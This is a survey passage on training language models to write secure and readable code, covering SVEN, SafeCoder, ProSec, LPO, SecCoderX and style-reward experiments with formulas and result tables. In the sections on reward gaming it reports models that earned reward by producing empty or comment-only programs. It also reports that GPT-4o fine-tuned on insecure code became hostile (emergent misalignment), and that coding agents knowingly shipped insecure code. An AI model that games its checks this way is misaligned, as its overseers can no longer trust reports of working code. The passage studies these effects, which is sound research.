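SafeCoder took its masks from SVEN, an earlier method that He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, designed for models that complete partly written programs. SVEN trains two prefixes without changing the model's own parameters. These prefixes are short sequences of numbers that influence the model as preceding text would. One steers it towards secure code and the other towards vulnerable code. Each is about 0.1% of the model's size, and a developer who wants secure code can discard the vulnerable-code prefix.

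The training data were 803 pairs covering nine types of vulnerability. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w_{\text{CT}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}} + w_{\text{KL}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the SFT loss on the changed tokens, using the prefix that matches the program. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}}$ is a contrastive loss that compares the two prefixes on the same tokens:

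$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}} = -\sum_t m_t \log \frac{P_{\text{match}}(x_t)}{P_{\text{match}}(x_t) + P_{\text{other}}(x_t)}$$

$P_{\text{match}}$ and $P_{\text{other}}$ are the probabilities of the token $x_t$ under the matching prefix and the opposite one. If the token `1024` in a vulnerable program has a probability of 0.4 under both prefixes, its loss is 0.69. If training raises the probability to 0.6 under the vulnerable prefix and lowers it to 0.1 under the secure one, the loss falls to 0.15. Vulnerable programs therefore act as negative examples for the secure prefix.

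$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ applies only to the unchanged tokens. It measures how much adding a prefix changes the model's predictions, so minimizing it limits the prefixes' effect on code unrelated to security.

He and Vechev tested SVEN on 18 short programming scenarios, each designed to elicit one type of vulnerability. They removed duplicates and generated programs that didn't compile, then checked the rest with CodeQL. The secure prefix raised CodeGen-2.7B's security rate from 59.1% to 92.3%, and the vulnerable prefix lowered it to 36.8%. With the secure prefix, the model's pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 14.0% to 11.7%, but its pass@100 hardly changed.

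Raising the contrastive weight $w_{\text{CT}}$ from 0.25 to 4 made the code more secure without much effect on correctness. Above 4, security stayed high but correctness fell sharply. So the negative examples helped, but weighting them too heavily damaged code that had nothing wrong with it. The lowest weight tested was 0.25, so we can't tell how well training on the secure programs alone would have worked.

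He and Vechev checked their pairs of vulnerable and repaired code by hand because many commits (saved changes to a project) that claim to fix a vulnerability also reorganise code, or don't fix one at all. When they trained on 19 times as many pairs without checking them, the generated code was worse in both security and correctness.

### Taking the vulnerable programs away

SafeCoder tests more directly what negative examples add. During instruction tuning, it trains the model on a standard instruction dataset mixed with 1,268 pairs of secure and vulnerable programs. He et al. took 803 of these pairs from SVEN. They found the rest by searching 145 million GitHub commits for likely repairs and keeping those where CodeQL found a vulnerability before the change and none after it. Only 465 pairs remained after cleaning and balancing.

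They then removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives security rates for two models.

| Training | StarCoder-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 62.9% | 69.9% |
| SafeCoder without the unlikelihood loss | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| SafeCoder without masks | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Full SafeCoder | 92.1% | 90.9% |

(The text of the paper says that removing the unlikelihood loss cost Phi-2 10.6 points, but its table gives a difference of 11.9.)

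Ordinary instruction tuning taught the models little about security, even though it made StarCoder-1B much better at writing correct programs. Adding secure programs accounted for 24 of the 29 points that SafeCoder gained over ordinary tuning on StarCoder-1B, and for 9 of the 21 points on Phi-2. Penalising the vulnerable programs accounted for the rest, which was about a sixth of the gain on StarCoder-1B and more than half on Phi-2.

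This probably understates what the vulnerable programs contributed. The version without the unlikelihood loss still used masks, which require a vulnerable program for comparison, so it learned from good examples with the important parts already marked. He et al. didn't test plain SFT on whole secure programs, which would have shown what a model can learn from unmarked good examples.

The exact sizes of these differences are also uncertain. The researchers sampled 100 programs per scenario but used only 60 scenarios, so a five-point difference could come from three scenarios changing from always vulnerable to always secure. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) argues that even thousands of attempts can't make up for a small number of security tasks.

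SafeCoder seemed to reduce correctness only slightly on separate tests. Its HumanEval pass@1 was 19.4% on StarCoder-1B and 46.1% on Phi-2, compared with 20.4% and 48.3% for ordinary tuning. Removing the unlikelihood loss, which penalizes vulnerable code, changed these scores by less than a point, so the penalty did no obvious harm to other code.

### Pairs from the model's own mistakes

If 145 million commits yield only 465 clean pairs, real repairs are a poor source of training data. *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) instead uses vulnerable code that models write themselves. Most programming tasks give a model little opportunity to write a vulnerability, and only about 0.7% of those in a standard instruction dataset triggered one. Xu and colleagues therefore used another model to rewrite ordinary tasks to involve risky situations, such as showing a user's text on a web page. The new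 tasks didn't mention security or ask for unsafe code, but they produced 25 times as many vulnerable programs.

When an automatic checker found a vulnerability, the researchers showed the model its program and the checker's report and asked for a repair. The repaired program became the preferred answer and the original became the dispreferred one. The researchers used repairs rather than programs that passed the checker at the first attempt because those programs may have left out the risky operation. The model could often fix a problem that it had failed to avoid, which suggests that it already had much of the necessary knowledge. Yan and Yao's probes, which could detect vulnerable code from a model's activations, also suggest this.

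Training on these pairs alone would teach a model to add security measures everywhere. For example, a function that makes text safe for a web page would corrupt text meant for a command line. ProSec therefore includes a second set of pairs for ordinary tasks, in which the normal program is preferred to the security-hardened one.

ProSec uses SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and compares the average log-probability per token. Training on ProSec's pairs reduced the share of vulnerable programs from 50.6% to 33.5% on Phi-3-mini and from 52.0% to 26.0% on CodeLlama-7B. Training on SafeCoder's pairs instead reduced the shares to 44.7% and 40.3%. General coding scores rose slightly with ProSec on both models.

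The second set of pairs was essential for preserving the model's general coding ability. When Xu and colleagues included only a tenth of the set, the share of vulnerable programs fell to about 6%, but the model's general coding score also fell, from 42.8% to 15.3%. With 70% of the set, 25.6% of programs were vulnerable and the coding score was 45.1%. Security rate alone would have ranked the model with the 15.3% coding score first.

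The main experiments compare datasets, so they don't show whether SFT on the repaired programs would have worked as well. They also measure security with the same kind of checker that labelled the training data. A model could therefore learn to avoid code the checker flags, which isn't always the same as avoiding vulnerabilities.

### Preferences confined to the changed code

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) compares SFT and preference training on the same data. Its dataset, DiSCo, contains about 10,000 pairs of Python programs that GPT-4o wrote from descriptions of known security problems. Each pair includes an explanation of the vulnerability and its repair, which models learn to write before the code. The checkers found problems in 37.4% of GPT-4o's supposedly secure programs, and in 12.7% after it had revised them once.

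The new training method, localised preference optimisation (LPO), applies SafeCoder's idea of a mask to SimPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta - \gamma) + \alpha \sum_t (1 - m^+_t) \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t})\right]$$

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\sum_t m^+_t \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\sum_t m^-_t \log \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})$$

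$|y^+|$ and $|y^-|$ are the lengths of the two answers. $\Delta$ measures how strongly the model prefers the secure version of the changed code, and the loss pushes it above a margin $\gamma$. The last term in the first line is the ordinary SFT loss on the rest of the secure answer, weighted by a small $\alpha$.

These are the results for StarCoder2-7B. The first column is the share of programs in which CodeQL or a second checker, Bandit, found any security problem, and the second is pass@1 on a Python version of HumanEval.

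| Training | Insecure | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| SFT on the secure programs | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| DPO on whole programs | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| SimPO on whole programs | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| LPO without the SFT term | 8.0% | 27.4% |

Preference training on whole programs gave no improvement over SFT alone, much as Yin and colleagues found for security when they added DPO after SFT. Restricting preference training to the changed code cut the share of insecure code by another 20 percentage points. Target-DPO, which focuses its penalty on faulty lines, had a similar advantage for correctness. These results suggest that studies can find no benefit from bad examples simply because their loss doesn't target the parts that are bad.

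The contrast might be smaller with other DPO and SimPO settings, since the scores after those stages are so close to the SFT scores that they may hardly have changed the model. Still, LPO gave the lowest insecure share in 15 of 16 combinations of model and security test. It was less reliable on correctness. On Mistral-7B, pass@1 was 37.1% after SFT but 28.7% after LPO. Some of the programs generated after LPO were needlessly complicated, with extra error handling and roundabout replacements for simple library calls.

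### Vulnerabilities missing from the training data

Developers can't collect examples of every possible weakness, so it matters whether a model learns to write secure code in general or only learns specific repairs. SVEN showed some signs of general learning. On four types of vulnerability absent from its training data, it raised the security rate from 53.4% to 77.1%, and on another 13 types from 49.1% to 57.3%.

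SafeCoder mostly didn't generalise this way. On vulnerability types it hadn't covered, the security rate went from 61.4% to 57.4% on StarCoder-1B, from 49.3% to 50.4% on CodeLlama-7B and from 63.3% to 62.8% on Phi-2. Only Mistral-7B improved substantially, from 57.7% to 67.4%. When He and colleagues trained Phi-2 on SVEN's pairs alone, which cover nine types, its security rate across all 60 scenarios was 69.2%, no better than after ordinary instruction tuning. Even with a penalty on bad code, the models seem to have learned mainly to avoid the particular mistakes they saw.

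A much wider range of examples may help. DiSCo covers 431 categories of weakness, compared with 25 for SafeCoder. StarCoder2 was retrained with LPO on DiSCo without any of the categories that appeared in two of the security tests. The share of insecure code still fell from 56.3% to 16.6% on one test and from 65.8% to 18.5% on the other. However, many categories overlap, so the remaining examples may have included weaknesses similar to those removed. The model also learned to consider possible security problems before writing code, which could help with any weakness.

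Training on vulnerable code as if it were good can also change how a model behaves outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure programs, where the answers didn't mention the vulnerabilities. The resulting model wrote insecure code and also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, which the original model never did. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure programs when the requests explained that they were for a computer security class. So a model can generalise very widely from imitation alone, and what it learns depends on the context as well as the code. SafeCoder's results show that secure examples don't necessarily make a model cautious in general.

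### Requiring code to be secure and to work

Code can be secure without working, since even an empty program has no vulnerabilities. Most of the experiments above measure security and correctness on separate sets of tasks, so they can miss a model that writes safe but broken code whenever a task looks risky. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* therefore argues that evaluators must check both on the same program.

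Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, did this for SafeCoder, ProSec and their own method, SecCoderX. Their main measure, the effective safety rate, gives each secure program credit for how well it works and gives vulnerable programs nothing:

$$\text{ESR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \cdot s_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of programs, $s_i$ is 1 if program $i$ is secure and 0 otherwise, and $f_i$ is its functionality score, between 0 and 1. Suppose three of four programs are secure, with functionality scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the fourth is vulnerable but fully working. The security rate is 75%, but the ESR is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 37.5%.

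The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The first three columns are averages over two security benchmarks, CyberSecEval and CWEval, and the last is pass@1 on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests.

| | Secure | Working | ESR | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before security training | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% | 79.9% |
| SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% | 62.1% |
| ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% | 59.5% |
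| SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% | 82.7% |

SafeCoder and ProSec lowered the ESR on all three models that Wu and colleagues tested. On CyberSecEval, for example, ProSec raised CodeLlama's security rate from 64.5% to 77.0%, but the average function score fell from 36.3% to 13.9%. The security gain came largely from the model becoming less useful on those tasks.

This had barely shown up in general coding tests. ProSec left CodeLlama's pass@1 on HumanEval+ unchanged at 26.0%, but pass@10 fell from 57.3% to 34.8%, so the model solved far fewer problems when given ten attempts. The squeezing effect would produce this pattern.

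The comparison may be a little unfair to SafeCoder, which was designed for use during a model's first instruction tuning. Some of its losses on Qwen may come from its ordinary instruction data, which could be worse than the data Qwen's developers used. On the older CodeLlama, SafeCoder raised HumanEval+ from 26.0% to 34.9%, but the ESR still fell.

SecCoderX uses GRPO, so the model learns from its own scored attempts. Scoring thousands of programs with CodeQL would take too long, so Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to detect vulnerabilities. For each task, they specify which type of vulnerability the detector should look for. It finds about 81% of the vulnerable programs in four test sets, but around 40% of the programs it flags are not vulnerable.

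They had no tests for most of the tasks either, so they used the model's original answer as a guide to what a working program should look like. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{length}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{length}}\,(1 + r_{\text{structure}})$$

A correctly formatted answer receives a format reward of 1, and a program that the detector classifies as secure receives an $r_{\text{vul}}$ of 2. The length reward is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original answer, and can fall to −2 outside that range. The structure reward, $r_{\text{structure}}$, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the program's structure is to the original's.

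A secure program of about the same length with a structural similarity of 0.8 scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6. A vulnerable program of the same length scores 2. An empty answer in the right format, with a similarity of zero, scores 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3, so the model can't gain by writing nothing.

SecCoderX raised the average ESR on all three models, but only by 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points; the paper's "10%" is a relative improvement. The gains were smaller on CWEval, which provides the strongest evidence because it checks function with unit tests. There, ESR rose by 3.9 points on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 1.4 on the 7B model, but fell by 0.9 on CodeLlama. On CyberSecEval, where Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether programs worked, ESR rose by 3.0 to 5.3 points.

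The gain seems to come from learning about security. When Wu and colleagues removed the vulnerability reward on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model's programs worked slightly better but were less secure, and 2.6 points of the 3.4-point gain in ESR disappeared. They didn't compare GRPO with SFT on the model's highest-scoring attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the low-scoring attempts contributed.

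Rewarding security directly works only if the checker scores some of a model's attempts higher than others. The reward in *SecureCodeRL* (2026) weights correctness at 0.6 and security at 0.4, using Bandit to look for insecure patterns. In the pilot test, Bandit found no problems in any program, so every program received the full security reward.

Agents that write whole projects may benefit from learning to plan for security before they code. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that agents that produced working but insecure programs were less than half as likely to have planned and tested effectively for hidden security risks. Training agents on planning and testing as well as coding improved security more than adding further coding examples did. The share of tasks with working code also rose, by 13.6 points on SusVibes and by 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified, a general test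 of software repair. Security training therefore need not make code less likely to work.

Kadam's comparison of 66 techniques for improving code quality is a reason to be cautious about smaller gains. On one current open model, Gemma 4 31B, security techniques reduced the number of checker warnings far more often than they raised the share of programs that were both secure and working. Kadam also compared each technique with simply sampling several programs and choosing the one that a ranking system scored highest. Across all the qualities studied, only one of the 66 techniques clearly did better than this on its own main target, about as many as chance would produce.

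### How secure current models' code is

Kadam tested thirteen current models and found that the more capable ones tended to write more secure code, but even the best are far from reliable. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six frontier agents on 450 tasks in several programming languages and found that their code usually worked but was rarely secure, which fits Kadam's results on SusVibes.

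Models do better on short programs. Gadey, Tohn and colleagues (2026) found in *SEEK* that Gemma 4 31B wrote code that was both secure and correct 64.7% of the time on CodeGuard+, a set of small tasks. In one failure, the model wrote a program that lists the files in a folder named by the user. The program pasted the name into a system command, so a user could type a second command after the name and the computer would run it. The score rose to 77.5% without further training when the system first predicted which weaknesses a task might involve and looked up real repairs. Examples of vulnerable and repaired code can therefore also help a model that only reads them.

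These problems also occur in software that people use. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined publicly deployed applications built by "vibe coding", where a person describes the software and an AI agent writes it. It found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of them, and about two-thirds of the 1,186 vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. Some arose because the agent never recognised a risk, but others arose because it forgot a security requirement or put working features first. Agents often recognised a risk and still delivered insecure code, so better judgement about code doesn't by itself lead a model to write secure code.

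## Style and readability: training experiments

No test or attack can show that a program is hard to read, so the results of style experiments depend heavily on who or what supplies the labels.

### What a tool can check and what needs a judge

A linter reads code without running it and warns about rule violations. Pylint, for example, reports unused imports, missing documentation and functions with too many arguments. Other tools count tokens or paths through the code. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, SFT alone produced most of the improvement on these kinds of measures.

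A linter can't check whether a name is good or, usually, whether a new function duplicates a helper already in the project. For example, `find_user` and `process_data` both follow Python's naming rules, but only the first describes what the function does. These checks need a judge, which in most training experiments is another language model.

### Turning a model's ratings into training data

Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) built *CodeUltraFeedback*, a preference dataset, from 10,000 coding instructions. They assigned 2,000 instructions to each of five preferences: following instructions, explaining the code, complexity and efficiency, readability, and coding style. For each instruction, they picked four models at random from a pool of 14 and gave each model a guiding principle for the assigned preference. GPT-3.5 then assessed the four answers together, rating each from 1 to 5 and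 explaining its ratings.

The highest-rated answer became the preferred answer in a DPO pair, and the lowest-rated became the dispreferred one. The researchers set aside 500 instructions for a test, now known as CODAL-Bench, in which a judging model compares each answer with a reference answer and rates it from 1 to 10.

The guidelines for rating readability dealt largely with comments and documentation. In one published example, GPT-3.5 described a search program's code as clear but rated it 2 out of 5 because its comments were minimal. A model trained on pairs built from such ratings learns to write more comments, which may or may not make the code easier to read.

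Weyssow and colleagues trained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct on the pairs. For SFT, they instead used about 100,000 answers that GPT-4 had written to other instructions. The first two columns below are average ratings on CODAL-Bench, with GPT-4's answers as the references.

| | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4 as judge | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.46 | 4.72 | 37.9% |
| SFT | 5.83 | 5.84 | 51.2% |
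| DPO | 6.79 | 5.08 | 42.3% |
| SFT then DPO | 7.08 | 5.85 | 43.1% |

Which method improved the model more depends on the judge. By GPT-3.5's ratings, DPO improved it more than three times as much as SFT did. By GPT-4's ratings, SFT improved it about three times as much as DPO did, and adding DPO to SFT gained only 0.01 points. Each judge's ratings favoured the method trained on that judge's output, since the DPO pairs came from GPT-3.5's ratings and the SFT examples from GPT-4's answers. DPO evidently trained the model to produce code that GPT-3.5 rates highly, but these results are poor evidence that it made the code more readable in general.

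DPO also reduced correctness. SFT raised pass@1 by 13.3 points, and the DPO stage that followed lowered it by 8.1. The labels may partly explain this drop. When Weyssow and colleagues had both judges rate HumanEval+ solutions for correctness and usefulness, GPT-4 rated solutions that passed the tests clearly higher than those that failed, while GPT-3.5 rated the two groups almost the same. A faulty program with good comments could therefore easily have become the preferred answer in a pair.

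### How far a model's rating can stand for a developer's

Two of the paper's authors rated 100 of the trained model's answers, 20 for each preference. GPT-3.5's ratings agreed with theirs more than theirs agreed with each other on readability (Cohen's kappa of 0.83 and 0.91, versus 0.64) and coding style (0.77 and 0.67, versus 0.60). On following instructions, GPT-3.5's agreement with them was only about 0.3. GPT-4's agreement with them on readability and style was lower than GPT-3.5's, between 0.37 and 0.48.

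These figures probably overstate how well GPT-3.5 can stand in for a developer. Two ratings counted as agreeing if they were up to two points apart, so a 7 matched a 9. All the answers also came from a model trained on GPT-3.5's ratings.

*Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (Sivapiran and Uddin, 2026) reports a similar check on 200 CODAL-Bench problems. GPT-3.5's kappa with a human annotator was 0.64 when ratings up to three points apart counted as agreement, 0.55 with two points and 0.38 with one. A judge like this can separate a very good answer from a very bad one but is much less reliable when two answers are close.

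Newer judges seem to do better. Kadam rated 440 programs for readability and maintainability. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with those ratings at a kappa of 0.74 and a second engineer at 0.63, so the model matched Kadam at least as well as another person did. This version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so these values aren't comparable with the earlier ones. However, the review also cites a study in which a model's readability scores for Python barely correlated with human ratings.

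### Using failing programs as the bad examples

Sivapiran and Uddin used CODAL-Bench to study whether preference training works better on a pretrained model or an instruction-tuned one. They trained both versions of five models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, by SFT on preferred answers, then continued training with either DPO or BoNBoN.

BoNBoN imitates best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one that scores highest. Sampling this way takes more computation for every request, so BoNBoN trains the model to give such an answer on the first attempt. Its loss combines SFT on the best answer in a group with a comparison between the best and the worst.

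To make the pairs, the researchers had each model answer programming tasks several times and ran the resulting programs. They chose a random passing program as the preferred answer and a random failing, non-empty program as the rejected one. For the quality pairs, they changed the prompts to ask for qualities such as readability and good style, but the paper describes no other way of choosing the rejected answers. The rejected programs therefore didn't work, but they weren't necessarily badly written. A model could learn to tell them from the preferred programs without learning anything about what makes code hard to read.

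The table gives averages calculated from the five models' results. In each cell, the first number is for models that started from the pretrained version, and the second is for models that started from the instruction-tuned version. Quality ratings are out of 10.

| Pretrained / instruction-tuned | Before | SFT | SFT then DPO | SFT then BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval pass@1 | 38.4% / 64.8% | 39.5% / 64.2% | 41.3% / 63.7% | 41.2% / 61.8% |
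| Following instructions | 0.60 / 3.85 | 0.70 / 3.88 | 0.77 / 4.05 | 0.82 / 4.06 |
| Readability | 0.62 / 5.31 | 0.71 / 4.89 | 0.71 / 5.29 | 0.78 / 5.26 |
| Complexity and efficiency | 0.64 / 4.54 | 0.77 / 4.64 | 0.75 / 4.84 | 0.85 / 4.83 |
| Coding style | 0.65 / 4.61 | 0.80 / 4.42 | 0.81 / 4.67 | 0.89 / 4.57 |
| Explanation | 0.61 / 4.85 | 0.69 / 4.90 | 0.70 / 5.18 | 0.72 / 5.15 |

The paper emphasises relative improvements, which are much larger when training starts from the pretrained versions. For example, pretrained CodeLlama's average quality rating rose by 75%, but only from 0.48 to 0.84 out of 10. Pretrained models haven't learned to respond to instructions, so ratings this low probably mean that most answers barely addressed the task. Even after preference training, every pretrained model except CodeLlama had much lower quality ratings than its instruction-tuned counterpart had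 before preference training.

Among the instruction-tuned models, nearly all the improvement in quality came from Llama 3 8B. Its average rating fell from 5.42 to 5.15 after SFT, then rose to 6.53 with DPO, so in this case training on comparisons helped after imitation had not. The other four models averaged 4.43 before training and 4.39 after SFT followed by DPO.

The pretrained Llama's correctness improved the most, from 37.2% to 47.0% with SFT and 53.0% with DPO. Its instruction-tuned version fell from 61.0% to 57.9% with SFT and 56.1% with DPO. The researchers made separate sets of pairs for correctness and quality, so these losses don't show that training for style damages correctness.

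The CodeLlama ratings look unreliable. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.60 before training, but Weyssow and colleagues, also using GPT-3.5 as the judge, reported 5.46 or 6.00 for the same model on the same test, depending on the reference answers. A difference that large suggests a problem with the prompts or the scoring, so the fall from 0.60 to 0.44 with DPO is weak evidence about preference training.

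### Rewarding code with fewer warnings

Reinforcement learning can use a linter's output directly, without preference pairs. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, combined Pylint, the type checker MyPy and several other tools into one quality score, which also covers some security, speed and reliability problems. Their reward for each program is

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{quality}}, \qquad r_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{1+W}$$

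where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the share of tests passed and $W$ is the total weight of the warnings. A minor remark weighs 0.5, a low-severity problem 1 and a critical one 10.

Researchers trained three small models on 200 problems designed to bring out differences in quality, and trained a second copy of each without the quality term.

| Without / with the quality reward | Quality score | Tests passed |
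|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 / 0.878 | 56.7% / 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 / 0.894 | 60.1% / 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 / 0.864 | 30.5% / 21.7% |

Correctness rose on two models and fell by 8.8 points on the third, although the paper's conclusion reports no loss. The weights may have contributed to that fall, because a working program with two low-severity warnings scores 0.67 (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.17), which is less than the 0.70 (0.2 + 0 + 0.5) for a program that fails every test but has no warnings.

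Annotators who didn't know which model had written each program preferred code from the version of the Qwen model trained for quality in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. In one example, that version left out an unused import, added type hints and handled an empty list at the start, which made the rest of the function simpler. The annotators' preference is better evidence than a rise in the score the model was trained on. But the same version also passed more tests, so some of the preference could reflect correctness instead of style.

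The experiment didn't include SFT on programs without warnings, so it doesn't show whether the low-scoring attempts were necessary. The tools check general Python rules, not whether code fits a particular project's conventions.

### How models game a style reward

In early experiments on security tasks, reported in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only for passing automatic checks. The model learned to avoid warnings by producing empty programs or nothing but comments. Maintainability scores have the same weakness. Kadam cites a case in which effectively empty output earned a perfect score with no code smells.

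A model can also learn to add comments just to earn more reward. In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (2024), a reward model scored programs line by line for correctness, and the model in training learned to write excessive comments because they were easier to produce than correct code. The researchers removed the incentive by scoring comments as neutral. That fix wouldn't suit a readability judge like the one in CodeUltraFeedback, which is meant to reward useful comments.

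To avoid rewarding empty programs, Yao and colleagues averaged the quality reward with the share of unit tests passed, and gave −1 to code that doesn't run. For maintainability, they used MyPy, which finds missing type annotations as well as real mistakes such as dividing text by a number. They report that the combined reward beat their other methods, including SFT on maintainable solutions, when a program had to be both correct and free of warnings. But they measured quality with the same checker that supplied the quality reward.

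The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends the stricter rule of rewarding secondary goals only in code that works. If Robeyns and Aitchison had followed it, the clean but failing program would have earned 0.20 instead of 0.70, well below the working program's reward.

Training on a checker's reward alone doesn't always end in empty programs. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a reward from static checks, which analyse a program without running it. Correctness rose in 15 of 20 comparisons across five benchmarks. The checks may have helped because they can catch some errors that would also make a program fail.

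Most of the losses were on Qwen2.5-Coder, whose HumanEval+ score fell from 84.1% to 78.7%. A simpler reward, which only required code to follow Python's grammar, did more harm to DiffuCoder, a model that drafts a whole program and then refines it instead of writing from left to right. Its HumanEval score fell from 65.2% to 49.4%. Ouyang and colleagues measured only correctness, so their results don't show whether any of these rewards improved style.

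### Comparing SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same warnings

Kadam made the most direct comparison, for style, between training on good examples alone and training on good and bad examples together. Kadam trained two current open models in three ways, using the same tests and checkers for each. SFT used programs that passed their tests and had no warnings. DPO used pairs of passing programs and preferred the one with fewer warnings. GRPO rewarded programs that passed and had no warnings.

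Each model then wrote four programs per task, and a ranking based on tests and warnings selected one. The untrained models went through the same selection, so the table shows what training added beyond selection. The first number in each cell is for Gemma 4 31B and the second for Gemma 4 26B-A4B.

| | Warnings per 1,000 lines | Complexity | Judge's rating (1–5) | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
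| No extra training | 19.2 / 20.7 | 8.9 / 9.9 | 4.48 / 4.27 | 94.0% / 86.4% |
| SFT | 16.7 / 18.1 | 8.5 / 9.6 | 4.54 / 4.37 | 87.4% / 88.7% |
| DPO | 15.1 / 16.7 | 8.7 / 9.7 | 4.51 / 4.19 | 85.5% / 90.5% |
| GRPO | 12.9 / 14.0 | 8.4 / 9.4 | 4.51 / 4.44 | 88.3% / 92.9% |

All three methods reduced warnings. DPO left slightly fewer than SFT, though the difference could be due to chance, while GRPO left about four fewer per 1,000 lines than SFT on both models. Learning from bad attempts may have helped the models follow the checkers' rules, but GRPO also generated new programs throughout training, which SFT and DPO didn't do.

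However, the code was hardly any better by other measures. Complexity barely changed, and the judge's ratings moved by at most 0.17 points. Average human ratings of the trained and untrained models' programs differed by at most 0.07 points, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

This is surprising, because programs with fewer warnings normally get higher human ratings. Across the programs that Kadam rated by hand, the correlation between warning count and rating was −0.81. Messy programs probably tend to have both many warnings and deeper problems, and training can remove the warnings without fixing the rest. Robeyns and Aitchison's annotators did notice an improvement, perhaps because the models in that study were much smaller and their code had more obvious faults to correct.

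The effect on correctness was mixed. HumanEval+ scores fell by 6 to 9 points on the larger Gemma model and rose by 2 to 6 on the other. None of the methods made a clear difference on programming contests held after both models were trained. The larger model already scored near the maximum on HumanEval+ before this training and may have been trained on its problems, so its lower scores are only weak evidence that training for style makes code less correct.

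More capable models write cleaner code without special training. Across the thirteen current models that Kadam tested, the correlation between success on new contest problems and the number of warnings per 1,000 lines was −0.96. Keeping code clean over many changes is harder. In SlopCodeBench, a benchmark Kadam cites, agents repeatedly extended their own programs, and the code usually became more verbose and less well structured. Asking the agents for better quality made their initial code cleaner but didn't slow the decline.

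## Developers' judgements: ratings, votes and accepted suggestions

Most of these experiments used a test, a tool or another model to determine which program was better. Developers have to use and maintain the code, so it matters whether they would have made the same choices. Their choices can also serve as training labels, and companies now collect them on a huge scale.

### Whether experienced programmers agree

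In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solve the same problem but differ in amount of commenting, division into functions, time and memory use, or readability. The researchers hired 73 programmers and had three of them rate each pair on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer the first program) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral point.

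The experts disagreed a great deal. Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 for ratings picked at random. The gap was smallest for readability, at 1.49, and largest for comments, at 1.93, almost the same as random. All the experts had passed a test that asked, for example, which of two programs had more comments, so they could see the differences but disagreed about which program they preferred. The ten engineers in Yin and colleagues' experiment agreed much more closely, but only on which program was simpler or shorter.

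This is a problem for training on style. The readability ratings behind CODAL-Bench favoured comments, and a DPO pair built from such a rating has the same format as a pair in which one program fails its tests. DPO therefore trains the model to favour one side of a matter of taste in the same way that it trains the model to favour code that passes its tests.

Mokhova and colleagues then had five models rate the same pairs. GPT-5 mini gave each rating about as often as the experts did, but its rating of a given pair was 1.85 points from the experts' average, compared with 1.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.25 for Qwen3-Coder-30B. An average is easier to match than a person's rating, so these figures don't show that the last two models agreed with the experts better than the experts agreed with each other. For one pair of Fibonacci programs, the experts' ratings were 5, 1 and 1, which differ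 from each other by 2.67 on average. GPT-5 mini's rating of 3 was only 0.67 from their mean, although no expert had chosen a rating near the middle of the scale.

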